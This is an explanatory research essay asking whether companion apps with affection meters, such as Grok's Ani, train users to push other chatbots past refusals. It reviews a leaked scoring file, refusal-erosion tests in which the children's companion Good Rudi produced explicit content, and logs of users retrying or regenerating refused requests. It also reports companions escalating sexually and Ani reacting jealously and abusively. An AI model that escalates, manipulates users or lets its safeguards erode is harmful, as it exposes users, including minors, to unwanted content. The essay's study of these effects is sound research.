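# Do AI companions that unlock explicit behaviour train users to push the limits of other AI models?

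## The claim and what it would take to show it

An AI companion is a chatbot product that simulates a continuing friendship or romance with its user. Replika, Paradot, Linky, HiWaifu and Nomi are among the most popular. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Some of these apps have an affection meter, a score for the simulated relationship that rises or falls with the user's messages. Some also have an unlock mechanic, which makes previously withheld behaviour available once the score or the amount of use is high enough. If users learn that persistence overcomes a companion's reluctance, will they also persist with AI models whose makers want them to refuse?

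In Paradot, according to Rauh and colleagues, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Ani, a companion in xAI's chatbot Grok, has what Euronews (2025) calls an "affection system", and MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes sexually explicit behaviour after a certain level of engagement. Suppose a man flirts with a character on an app of this kind for three weeks, and it stays coy until he has earned enough points, then becomes explicit. The following week he asks a general assistant, the sort of chatbot people use for emails and homework, to play a sexual scene with him, and it declines. He may give up, or he may ask again several times, changing the story. The claim is that his time on the app makes him more likely to keep asking.

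*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a language model declines a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. They range from a curt denial to an explanation with alternatives. Jailbreaking is deliberately getting a model to produce what its maker has set it to refuse. Much ordinary behaviour falls between accepting a refusal and jailbreaking. Someone who rewords an innocent medical question because the model misread it is retrying, but it would be odd to call that pushing the limits. A study that counts every retry as boundary-pushing will greatly overestimate how common it is.

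People can also learn without a companion app that pushing a model's limits works. The New York Times described a woman, Ayrin, whose conversations with Leo, her ChatGPT partner, were tame at first. Over several weeks she found that the right prompts would make Leo sexually explicit, although OpenAI had trained its models not to produce erotica. ChatGPT has no affection meter that unlocks explicit behaviour. The claim can therefore only be that unlock mechanics make pushing limits more common or more persistent, since users also do it without them.

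### Four terms from the psychology of learning

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. A child whines at the supermarket checkout, the father buys sweets, and next week the child whines sooner. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour once the reward stops. If the father refuses to buy sweets for a month, the whining fades. How quickly it fades depends in part on the reinforcement schedule, the rule for which responses are rewarded.

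Generalisation is when a learned behaviour appears in situations other than the one where it was learned. For example, a child who gets sweets by whining at their father might also try it on a grandmother who has never bought them any. Discrimination is learning that a behaviour works in one situation but not in another, so the child whines at their father but not at their mother.

Below, "carry-over" means generalisation from a companion app to a different AI model. The obvious objection is that adults are fairly good at telling these contexts apart, and know that an office assistant, unlike a dating game, is not a game.

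### The four links

The claim is a chain, and each part could fail separately:

1. The app rewards persistence or escalation.
2. Users acquire a habit from that reward.
3. The habit carries over to other models.
4. Those models sometimes reward it too, which keeps it alive.

Inspecting an app can show whether it rewards persistence, but persistence could mean returning every day or pressing on after a refusal. A user who gets points for logging in every day learns, if anything, to log in every day, not to press on after a refusal. Rauh and colleagues describe levelling as "a system of incentives for certain behaviour", where the behaviour is simulating a relationship and the end goal is revenue. To support the claim, an app would have to give points for pushing a reluctant character, or deliver explicit content just after the user has pushed. Points for typing anything, or for spending money,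 would count against the claim, and a penalty for pushiness would count heavily against it. On some apps, the character may not resist at all. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual.

It is harder to show that users have formed a habit, because someone who fills a meter may only be following the rules of a game. If users push more the longer they use the companion, and keep pushing for a while after the points stop, that would look like a habit. If they stop as soon as the meter disappears, they have only learned a rule. A third possibility, between these two, is that users come to believe that AI models give in if you keep pushing. They could carry that belief to another model, as they could a habit, but a few firm refusals should correct it faster.

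The cleanest evidence for carry-over would be an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to a companion with an unlock mechanic or to the same companion with everything open from the start, let them use it for some weeks, then give everyone an assistant that refuses a request and count the retries. More retries in the unlock group would support the claim. Equal numbers would count against it if the unlock group had learned to push limits inside the app, because that would show discrimination between the app and the assistant. Ideally, the refused request would not be sexual, since a general habit of pushing limits should show up there too.

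Testers can check the last link, that other models sometimes reward pressing, without studying companion users. They can count how often a model refuses a request and then grants it on a later try. OpenAI has conceded part of the point. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* quotes the company writing in 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If models never gave way, a narrower claim could still hold, predicting a burst of pressing when companion users first meet an assistant, followed by extinction as the pressing goes unrewarded.

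Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides the best evidence so far on what people do after a refusal, using public logs of conversations with 15 language models. These models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt from one user and answer a near-identical prompt from another. Which user gets the refusal is nearly random, so any difference in what the two do next is probably due to the refusal. Thirteen groups of conversations, each pairing one model with one set of users, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. After a refusal, then, users commonly gave up a little more often or carried on much as before, which is not what one would expect if most of them had learned to treat a refusal as negotiable.

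Users of GPT-3.5 whose prompts the moderation software had scored as risky behaved differently. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages retried or escalated the request. About 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with under 5% after the model had complied. Other users, 41% of those who continued after a refusal, sent a blank message that made the model generate again, and they often then got what it had refused. This shows the fourth link directly, though only for a model that is now old. Kireyev attributes the pattern to persistent repeat users "for whom a refusal is friction to push past". The logs do not record where they learned this behaviour.

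Whether a retry succeeds depends partly on luck, which could provide a test of reinforcement. If users whose retries happen to succeed retry more in later conversations than users whose retries happen to fail, success reinforces the behaviour.

### The nearest existing work

No published study appears to have tested the whole chain of reward, habit and carry-over to other AI models. The closest statement of it comes from Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose "norm leakage" in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*: users give a chatbot blunt commands, its smooth compliance reinforces the bluntness, and they then become blunt with other humans. This involves the same steps, except that the habit carries over to humans instead of other AI models.

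Some experiments support the carry-over part of the claim. Gu and colleagues review studies by Tey and colleagues, with 1,261 participants in all, in which people worked with the same GPT-4 model described either as an AI or as a human called Alex. Those who thought they were working with an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In economic games with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger found that people who had played with uncooperative bots cooperated less with humans afterwards. These are modest, short-term effects, and Gu and colleagues concede that nobody knows how durable they are or whether they are stronger in heavy users of very compliant systems.

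Gu and colleagues note that spillover is more likely between situations that people perceive as similar. This counts in the claim's favour, because a companion app and a general assistant are both a text box with a language model behind it, so they seem more alike than a chatbot and a colleague. But the experiments bear only indirectly on jailbreaking. They found that harshness and distrust carried over, and no participant had to decide whether to try again after a refusal.

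*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for an effect on how people treat other AI models. The researchers surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions, then had 110 of them begin weekly chats with a plain chatbot, Study Bot, over four weeks. Participants' ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure, which the researchers call a carry-over effect. The two sets of ratings diverged on 16 of 22 measures in the second week and began to converge again from the third.

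The result is weaker evidence on this question than its name suggests. The study measured perceptions, such as how much agency the bot seemed to have and how attached users felt, not what users did when it declined a request. Without a comparison group of people who had never used a companion, it is also hard to rule out that some people rate every chatbot highly. And Study Bot was not much like an office assistant, because its instructions began by describing it as an AI companion. Still, the study makes it less plausible that users keep their experiences of different AI products entirely separate.

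### Selection and substitution

If a survey found that companion users jailbreak other models twice as often as everyone else, the result would be consistent with the claim. It would also be consistent with selection, meaning that people already inclined to test limits choose both companions and jailbreaking. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said she was drawn to Kindroid because it could make explicit images, which Replika and Nomi could not, and to another app because its images could be more explicit still. She wanted such images before any unlocking system could have taught her to want them. Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes a similar pattern in groups. Some of the communities behind harmful character chatbots already existed online and adopted the bots to serve their existing interests, while others formed specifically around evading safeguards.

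Selection can badly distort a comparison. For one model, Koala-13b, Kireyev found that users who had met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who had not. The gap fell to 3 points after adjustment for what the users had asked. Most of the apparent effect of refusal came from differences between people who sent risky prompts and people who did not. A raw comparison of companion users with non-users could be distorted in the same way.

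Substitution could have the opposite effect, because users who get explicit content from a companion have less reason to jailbreak other models. An unlock mechanic might therefore even reduce the pressure on general assistants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that when Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots, teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives, and small developers began recruiting them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) infers from users' complaints about too little sexual content that tight restrictions may send people to less regulated platforms. Both suggest that users who cannot get what they want from one product look for another. Neither shows how many turned to a general assistant instead, and Reddit threads asking for alternatives would miss a teenager who quietly started trying to jailbreak ChatGPT.

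The three explanations come apart on what happens over time:

| Explanation | Companion users compared with other people | The same person after starting the app | After the app withdraws explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | More jailbreaking, especially where the app has an unlock mechanic | Jailbreaking rises | Rises most among users whom the app had rewarded for pressing |
| Selection | More jailbreaking, with or without an unlock mechanic | No change | No particular prediction |
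| Substitution | Less jailbreaking for sexual content than among equally interested non-users | Falls for sexual content, no change for the rest | Rises, whatever the app had rewarded |

The middle column is the most important, since a person's own earlier behaviour is the best available control for temperament. Comparing users of Nomi, which has no levels, with users of Paradot, which does, would reintroduce selection bias because users chose those apps, possibly for the levels. More than one explanation can also be true at once. If the mechanic trains some users to push limits and satisfies others so well that they stop, the average effect could be near zero even though both effects are real.

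Without the full experiment, each link in the claim has to be checked against different evidence. Audits of companion apps can show what earns points. Laboratory work on learning bears on whether rewarded persistence becomes a habit and how long it lasts. Studies of loot boxes (video-game purchases or rewards whose contents are decided by chance) bear on whether a habit from one product spreads to a related one, in that case gambling. Tests of models under repeated pressure measure how well persistence works. Surveys and chat logs can show who jailbreaks and whether they also use companions, but rarely which came first. Users' own accounts sometimes give the order, but they rely on memory and come only from people who chose to post. Regulation is useful mostly because a rule that removes a reward on a known date lets researchers compare the same users before and after.

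## What companion apps reward and unlock

Most companion apps do not publish how they score users, so it is hard to tell whether they reward people for pressing on after a refusal. Ani, the anime girlfriend in Grok, is an exception because its scoring rules leaked. In *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, cyoungberg, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted what appears to be the configuration of Grok's companions. The undated file lists Ani; Rudy, a red panda who tells children's stories; and Bad Rudy, who swears and insults people. It probably comes from the first days or weeks after Ani's launch in July 2025, because it does not include Valentine, a male companion that Elon Musk was still promising that month, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*. xAI may have changed the rules since.

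### How Ani keeps score

Ani's affection meter runs from 0 to 100. The file lists a separate address for the meter on xAI's servers, which suggests that the app makes a second call to a language model just for scoring. That model receives xAI's grading instructions and the conversation so far, and returns the number of points to add or subtract. The total determines which of five states the relationship is in.

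| State | Score | How xAI tells Ani to sound |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0–5 | A bit sad and downhearted |
| Neutral | 6–35 | Happy, curious, intrigued by the user |
| Interested | 35–60 | Soft and light-hearted |
| Attracted | 61–75 | Soft and velvety, expecting better compliments and some flirting |
| Intimate | 76–100 | Sexy, and open to sexual compliments or topics |

A score of 35 falls under two states, presumably by mistake. xAI wrote only three sets of grading rules for the five states and labelled them neutral, interested and intimate.

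| What the user does | Neutral rules | Interested rules | Intimate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind or curious | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Takes an interest in Ani's life | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Shares something personal | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Tries to be funny | No rule | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
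| Pays a creative compliment | No rule | +5 to +10 | No rule |
| Makes a light romantic remark | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Pays a sexual compliment or raises a sexual topic | No rule | No rule | +5 to +10 |
| Is "inappropriate" for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | No rule |
| Is rude | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Is a "turn off" | No rule | No rule | −3 to −8 |
| Repeats himself or herself | No rule | −1 to −3 | No rule |
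| Asks Ani to perform an action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI doesn't define "inappropriate", so the scoring model has to decide what counts. Sexual compliments earn points only under the intimate rules, so an explicit remark at an earlier stage is the obvious candidate. The instructions are also unclear about what to grade. They begin with the user's approach, but the last line tells the model to judge Ani's response. If Ani has just played along with an explicit remark, the model might treat the remark as welcome and deduct no points.

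A button labelled "Hot", which asks Ani to change outfit, stays locked until the user has 200 experience points. The locked button's text is "We need to reach level 3." The meter stops at 100, so experience must be a separate count, perhaps a running total of everything the user has earned. The file contains no rule for experience. It also doesn't give a new user's starting score or show which grading rules apply in the attracted state.

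### How well other sources support the file

The description of Ani's character is well supported. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* confirms that Grok's website exposed the instructions behind Ani and several other personas. MediaPost quotes phrases from xAI's instructions, such as "codependent" and "always a little horny", that match the system prompt in the file (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts). Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot* quotes a longer matching passage about Ani being "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user. These sources support only the persona, so the description of the points system could still be wrong or out of date.

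The best outside source on the scoring is Conger's 2025 New York Times article, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. Conger reports that users who progress through "levels" of conversation unlock racier content, including the option to strip Ani down to lingerie, which fits the locked outfit button. Citing "online guides", Conger says the companions reward long conversations, sharing hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics. Those guides may be based on the same leaked file, so they are weak confirmation at best. They also don't fully match the file, because under the leaked rules ordinary conversation earns nothing, however long it lasts. xAI did not respond when Conger asked about the chatbots and their guardrails. The evidence for levels and an outfit unlock is therefore fairly secure, but the exact numbers rest on one anonymous upload.

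### How long the climb takes

Under the leaked rules, a user who sends only light romantic remarks could reach intimacy in seven to thirteen messages. This is a calculation, not a measurement of real users, and it assumes that the rules for the interested state also cover the attracted state. The user starts at 6 points, the bottom of the neutral state, and needs 76 for intimacy. Each remark earns 5 to 10 points under the neutral rules, then 6 to 12 under the interested rules. With the highest award every time, three messages bring the score to 36 and four more bring it to 84. With the lowest, six messages bring it to 36 and seven more bring it to 78.

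The range depends on the gap in the file. If the intimate rules apply from 61 instead, a romantic remark in the attracted state adds only 2 to 4 points, and the slow route takes sixteen messages while the fast route still takes seven.

Under the first assumption, a user who never flirts and only asks about Ani's life needs 20 to 50 messages to unlock explicit behaviour. A user who only makes small talk never unlocks it.

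Thirteen messages fit in a short chat, and the file sets no daily limit on points, so someone who knew the rules could go from a first greeting to the intimate state in one sitting. This is much faster than the three weeks of patient flirting imagined at the start. It also gives a user few chances to learn anything in the early stages, unless the score falls or the user starts again.

### What the points would teach

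Ani's meter deducts points for pushiness, which counts against the claim. A user at 6 points who opens with an explicit remark drops to 1 or lower, where Ani sounds downhearted. The penalty also grows as the relationship progresses, from 5–10 points to 8–14.

The penalty is not severe, however. Under the neutral rules, one or two romantic remarks make up for an inappropriate one, and under the interested rules it takes between one and three. A user who tries something explicit every few messages could still progress, but more slowly. We can't tell from the points table whether users would experience this as a punishment or as a normal part of playing.

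The rules most resemble shaping, which means training a behaviour by rewarding steps that come progressively closer to it. Someone teaching a dog to roll over first gives it a treat for lying down, then only for turning onto its side. xAI's rules change in a similar way. In the interested state, a light romantic remark earns 6 to 12 points. Once the relationship is intimate, the same remark earns 2 to 4, while a sexual compliment earns 5 to 10. A user who wants to get from 76 to 100 needs three to five sexual compliments or six to twelve romantic remarks. Romantic remarks still raise the score, but a user who wants it to keep rising quickly has to become more explicit.

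If a habit learned this way carried over to another model, it would probably look like gradual escalation. The user would begin with something harmless and push a little further with each request, without repeating one that the model had declined. An experiment that counted only retries after a refusal would miss this.

The rules might also lead users to believe that an AI model's reluctance is a stage they can get past with the right approach, which would support the claim. Ani is supposed to find sexual talk inappropriate at 30 points but welcomes it at 80, and someone who has watched that change could reasonably draw this conclusion. It is correct for Ani's meter but may be quite wrong for an assistant whose maker wants it to decline every time, and users couldn't learn the difference from the app.

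No rule rewards users for pressing on after Ani has declined. The closest thing is the treatment of actions. xAI told the scoring model to leave the score unchanged whenever the user asks Ani to do something, and undressing is on the list of things she can be asked to do. A user could therefore keep asking without gaining or losing points, apart from the 1 to 3 points that the interested rules deduct for repetition. The locked outfit button states its condition, so the user does not have to discover it by trial and error, which makes the outfit seem more like an ordinary game goal than a lesson in pressuring a partner until she gives in.

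### Explicit replies at a low score

All of this assumes that Ani holds back until the score is high enough, which there is good reason to doubt. In the last line of the leaked system prompt, xAI tells Ani to "Be explicit and initiate most of the time." The instruction has no condition attached and applies from the first message, although MediaPost and Daily Citizen both describe such behaviour as starting after a certain amount of engagement.

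The rest of the prompt does not make things clearer. Ani is supposed to talk as if she and the user had just met, but also to be in a committed, codependent relationship with them. The app adds the voice instruction for the current state to this same prompt, so a new user in the neutral state would be talking to a model with instructions to sound curious and happy, act like a new acquaintance, be madly in love and be explicit. Only testing can show which of these instructions the model follows.

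The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, tested the app shortly after the launch. Desmarais reports that an employee got disturbing sexual content from Ani with "minimal testing", before turning on "spicy" mode. NCOSE's *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* adds that the exchanges can become more explicit as the user advances, and that all of this was available before the user turned on spicy mode. Daily Citizen quotes the group calling Ani "immediately sensual".

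This evidence is useful but rough. NCOSE wants Apple and xAI to act, and its test relied on a single employee. Spicy mode is also a setting, not a level on the meter. According to a Grok response to Desmarais, the adult version "requires explicit user commands to unlock". The test shows that sexual content appeared quickly, before that setting was on. It does not show the employee's score at the time. Minimal testing makes a high score less likely, though the score could have climbed fast. Ani being sensual from the start and more explicit later is also consistent with a meter that changes how explicit Ani gets but never blocks sexual content entirely.

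Users similarly told Conger that Ani turned to sexual topics sooner than Valentine did. One user, Carlos, described Ani as "all in" at any mention of role-play. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. This fits the system prompt, in which xAI makes Ani extremely jealous and possessive.

If Ani behaves like this in the neutral state, a single explicit message can lower the meter by 5 to 10 points and still get an explicit reply. Users who care about the score lose points, but for those who mainly want the reply, early pushing works despite the penalty. However, it works on the first attempt, and someone who never meets resistance from Ani has no chance to learn that resistance gives way. Explicit replies in the neutral state therefore mostly make the meter less important, and they don't support the claim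 that Ani trains users to push limits.

### Grok's companions in later tests

*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, covers Grok as it was between November 2025 and January 2026. Testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some with honest birth dates and some with false ones, and tried Grok's iPhone app, website and X account. They used free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaking because they judged that most teenagers could not do it.

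They found that the relationship levels were still there half a year after the launch. Users raised the level by spending time talking to the companion and by doing things it "likes". They could also unlock clothing by keeping up "streaks" of unbroken use, as on social media and in mobile games. Streaks reward users only for coming back. They do not appear in the leaked file, so they were probably added later.

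Common Sense Media also found that the companions sent push notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios, with the app again initiating the exchange. The group concludes that these features create dependency. That is plausible, but using test accounts can only show that the features exist, not how real teenagers respond to them.

The most relevant finding concerns Good Rudi, a storytelling panda with no romance to unlock and the only companion available to teenagers who gave their real age in the app. Common Sense Media reports that in long conversations, Good Rudi started answering in the voices of the adult companions and producing explicit sexual content, even with Kids Mode on. This is refusal erosion, the weakening of a model's refusals or safeguards over the turns of a conversation. It fits the claim more closely than anything in Ani's scoring rules, because a safeguard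 that xAI meant to keep in place failed as the user kept talking. The explicit content could work as a reward for continuing even if xAI did not intend it as one.

How much a teenager would learn from the breakdown depends on how long it took and whether the testers were pressing for sexual content or just talking. The finding doesn't establish either. The adult voices suggest that the app fails to keep its characters separate. If that is the cause, a long conversation alone might produce sexual content, even for a user who hadn't asked for any. That user would have no reason to connect the result with persistence.

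In an April statement, NCOSE (2026) describes a user who was clearly pressing. One of its researchers opened a conversation with Good Rudi, which offered a childish story. "After some prompting", the researcher got a graphic sexual story about two adults instead. This is a single account from a group campaigning against the product, and NCOSE does not report how many attempts failed. Still, it agrees with the earlier test and suggests that xAI had not fixed the problem three months later. Given both tests, the children's companion may be the Grok companion most likely to teach users that persistence overcomes refusals, even though it has no known unlock mechanic, because it is the one that is supposed to refuse.

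Evidence on how Ani's scoring has changed is limited. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), a review by a blogger who signs as Alex, compares the app in February and April 2026. Alex reports that the app still had five levels in April, but level 3 took two to three days instead of four to five. A blunt message lost the user 3 or 4 points, down from 5 to 8, and reaching certain levels set off short animated scenes. If this is right, the penalties, which are the part of Ani's design that counts most clearly against the claim, have become weaker.

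The review seems to conflict with the leaked file in places. Alex gives a range of −10 to +15 points per message and says it had not changed, whereas the file has −14 to +12. Alex gives no source for the figures, which may be guesses or come from other people's guides. In the review, reaching level 3 takes days of regular use, far longer than the seven to thirteen messages needed to reach the intimate state. This makes sense if levels depend on the separate experience count and not on the meter. Characters also seem to reward different things. With Kai, a male companion that xAI added in early 2026, the review found that curiosity about his past scored well and compliments did little.

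### Levels and chance draws in other apps

Ani is one character in one app, and an unusually explicit one. The best source for a wider view is the audit by Rauh and colleagues of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because they had the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script to test each app on a freshly reset Android phone and recorded the screen. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, the second covered everything available without paying, including a small number of messages to the character, and the third covered what a subscription added. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what notifications it sent.

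The whole team annotated the first round, and two people independently annotated each app in the other two rounds. They looked partly for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by manipulating information or choices. They recorded 87 that involved information, 100 that involved choices and 89 of other kinds, as well as 171 instances of human-like presentation and 32 of erotic or objectifying content. These counts show how often annotators noticed something but don't measure how strongly it affects users.

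The features that matter here vary a great deal between the five apps:

| App | Relationship levels | Reward for daily use | Chance draws | Erotic or objectifying items recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | None reported | 4 |
| Replika | Yes | Yes | None reported | 0 |
| HiWaifu | No | No | None reported | 2 |
| Nomi | No | No | None reported | 2 |

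Linky and Replika have relationship levels like Paradot's, but Rauh and colleagues did not use the apps long enough to show how explicit the "intimacy" becomes at higher levels. In Paradot, the level sometimes jumped without explanation. A user who does not know what earned a reward may repeat whatever they did just before it, which could be flirting, asking again after a polite brush-off, or just as easily something unrelated, such as talking about the weather.

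The table shows little evidence that apps use levels to hold back sexual content. Linky accounts for three quarters of the erotic items. It shows sexualised images on its first screen and sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Some messages in the app were sexually explicit, though the researchers could not always tell whether a character or another human had written them. In the reviews they analysed, some users complained that Linky had too much sexual content. Replika, which does have levels, produced no erotic items during the test. The app with the most sexual content therefore gives users much of it without their having to earn it, which makes it a poor place to learn persistence.

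Most of the other rewards in these apps encourage users to return or to promote the app. Linky, Paradot and Replika give users in-app currency for their first visit of each day. Linky and Paradot also reward users for switching on notifications. Paradot and HiWaifu reward them for inviting friends, and Linky rewards them for following the company on TikTok or YouTube. Rauh and colleagues report no reward for persuading a reluctant character to comply.

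Linky users spend in-app currency to draw cards at random, some rarer than others, a format known as gacha. The app also has slot-machine games. The card draws resemble variable-ratio reinforcement, the reward schedule that slot machines use, because the prize comes after an unpredictable number of tries. But they reward users for paying for another draw. To train users to push the limits of other AI models, the draws would have to teach a habit that carries over from buying cards to rewording a refused request, and the two have little in common beyond trying again.

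The annotators agreed that the apps locked features behind levels, but not on whether this is a dark pattern. They disagreed about when a common way of keeping users interested becomes manipulation, and certain adverts and rewards for inviting friends raised the same question. In the category where most of these cases fell, annotators disagreed on 11 of 89 items, or 12%, about twice the average rate. The disagreement is reasonable, since many video games lock content behind levels and few people would call that manipulative in itself. The companion apps are unusual because the locked content is a character's affection.

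They also disagreed about a chatbot that made an encounter more sensual when the user had been talking about something else. Some saw this as a tactic for escalating the relationship, while others thought it acceptable if the user had set the character to be flirty. As in Carlos's experience with Ani, the app escalated while the user held back.

Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that their short walk-throughs could not show what the apps unlock after further levelling or how characters behave over long conversations. They also did not set out to test how people respond. They signed up as a man looking for a woman, which may have affected what the apps showed them. The biggest gap for the present question is that they sent only a few messages and did no adversarial testing, so they did not check whether a character that declines something will do it on the third request. An app with a points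 system that doesn't reward pushing limits could still reward it through a character's replies, as seems to have happened with Good Rudi.

*Gamifying intimacy* (Ge and Hu, 2025) examines longer use of XingYe, a Chinese companion platform with features from role-playing games. Ge and Hu used autoethnography, in which researchers treat their own experience as data, for nine months. They describe tiered progression systems and gacha-style rewards (chance draws), much like those in Linky, and a market in which users trade the characters they have made. The study confirms that levels and chance draws are not limited to Grok or to apps popular in Europe. It cannot show how common any particular reaction is, because researchers studying their own use are not typical users.

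Ge and Hu argue that XingYe makes affection "efficient, quantifiable and achievement-oriented". If so, its users are learning to treat closeness as something they can work towards and complete. Someone with that attitude might well see another model's refusal as one more stage to get past, but they might equally notice that the model has no such stages and stop trying.

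## What learning experiments say about rewarded persistence

How people learn from rewards partly determines whether a companion user gives up when another model refuses. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1930s, mostly in rats and pigeons. Their experiments show fairly convincingly that unreliable rewards can make an animal persist, but it is much less clear from them whether a person who learned to persist with one chatbot would also persist with another.

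### Reward schedules in the laboratory and in companion apps

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) reports about 70,000 hours of recorded behaviour, mostly by pigeons. Each hungry bird stood in a box and could peck a lit disc on the wall. Some pecks gave it about four seconds' access to grain. The researchers changed the schedule, the rule for which pecks earned grain, and watched how the pecking changed. Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules depend on the time since the last reward. Both can be fixed or variable.

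| Schedule | Which response pays | Typical pattern | Nearest companion feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth one, such as every hundredth peck | A pause after each reward, then a fast run | A level that takes a set number of points |
| Variable ratio | One that comes after an unpredictable number of others | Fast and steady, with hardly any pauses | Chance draws and, loosely, a meter whose increments vary |
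| Fixed interval | The first one after a set time | Slow after a reward, then faster as the next one comes due | Daily rewards and streaks |
| Variable interval | The first one after an unpredictable time | Moderate and steady | Checking for messages that a character sends at odd times |

The patterns follow Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*, a textbook figure based on data Skinner published in 1961. People behave similarly, according to Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*. They respond faster when the reward depends on how much they do than when it depends on time, and more steadily when they can't predict the reward.

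Levels most resemble a fixed-ratio schedule. When every two-hundredth peck earned food, one of Ferster and Skinner's pigeons rested for a few seconds to over a minute after eating, then pecked about four times a second until the next reward. Similarly, a user should ease off after reaching a level and then work steadily towards the next. Daily rewards are more like a fixed-interval schedule, because once a user has collected the day's coins, further visits earn nothing until the next day. A streak adds a penalty for missing a day.

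A schedule only determines when an existing behaviour is rewarded. To get a pigeon to start pecking, Ferster and Skinner sometimes used shaping, giving it grain for movements that came closer and closer to a peck. If the experimenter accidentally rewarded the bird as its head swung past the key, it might start rocking like a pendulum, sometimes for a long time. Paradot's unexplained jumps in level could leave users with equally arbitrary habits.

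A meter whose increments vary, like Ani's, is harder to classify. The points for a light romantic remark vary, so the number of messages before an unlock does too, much as on a variable-ratio schedule. But every such remark earns something. Ferster and Skinner argued that progress towards a reward can itself be rewarding, since a peck that earns no grain still brings the bird closer to one that does. They built a kind of progress bar for pigeons, a strip of light on the key that lengthened as the pecks added up.

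If points work as small rewards, a user who flirts with Ani is rewarded almost every time. This is close to continuous reinforcement, in which every response is rewarded. Behaviour learned this way usually fades fastest once the rewards stop.

### Why unreliable rewards produce persistence

The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that a behaviour rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after the rewards stop than one rewarded every time or nearly every time. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O’Malley and Tunney, 2016) tested this effect on 122 people from the University of Nottingham, most in their twenties, using a simulated slot machine.

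On each turn, players chose whether to gamble 3p or skip. The machine paid on 70% of gambles for some players and 30% for others, with an average prize of 20p. Players waited either 3 or 10 seconds between turns. Once a player had £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the researchers counted how often the player still gambled over the next 50 turns.

As predicted, players who had won less often kept gambling for longer. The effect depended on timing, since it appeared mainly in players who had both the 30% machine and the long wait. More impulsive players also persisted longer, which is a small example of the selection problem, in that some people keep trying whatever their history of rewards.

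Two features of the design weaken the result. The researchers excluded three players who stopped gambling almost as soon as the wins ended, apparently because they were content with their £10. All three were in the group with rare wins and long waits, so excluding them made that group look more persistent. The groups also had different amounts of practice. On these payouts, someone who started with nothing and never skipped would need about 76 turns to reach £10 on the 70% machine and about 256 on the 30% machine. Some of the extra persistence could come from playing more than three times as many turns.

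Even so, simple probability makes the effect unsurprising. Suppose that one try in five is rewarded, at random. Each try then has a 0.8 chance of failing, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone who has failed ten times may reasonably suspect that the rewards have stopped, but it could still be bad luck, and a single failure is hardly evidence. If every try has been rewarded until now, one failure is enough to show that something has changed.

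| Share of tries that used to pay | Chance of ten failures in a row if nothing has changed | Failures in a row needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | Less than 0.001% | 3 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 29 |

By this calculation, a careful player on the generous slot machine would become suspicious after about three losses, and one on the stingy machine after about nine. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a similar explanation, in which persistence depends on how many expected rewards have been missed. When rewards are rare, missing the same number takes more tries. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* makes the related point that when conditioned fear was trained unreliably, it is harder to tell when training has ended and extinction has begun.

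This explanation offers only limited support for carry-over. It concerns someone trying to detect a change in a familiar setting, whereas a companion user who opens an unfamiliar assistant has no past successes there to compare with. They would persist for the same reason only if they assumed that the assistant gives in about as often as the companion did, which would be a belief about AI models rather than a habit.

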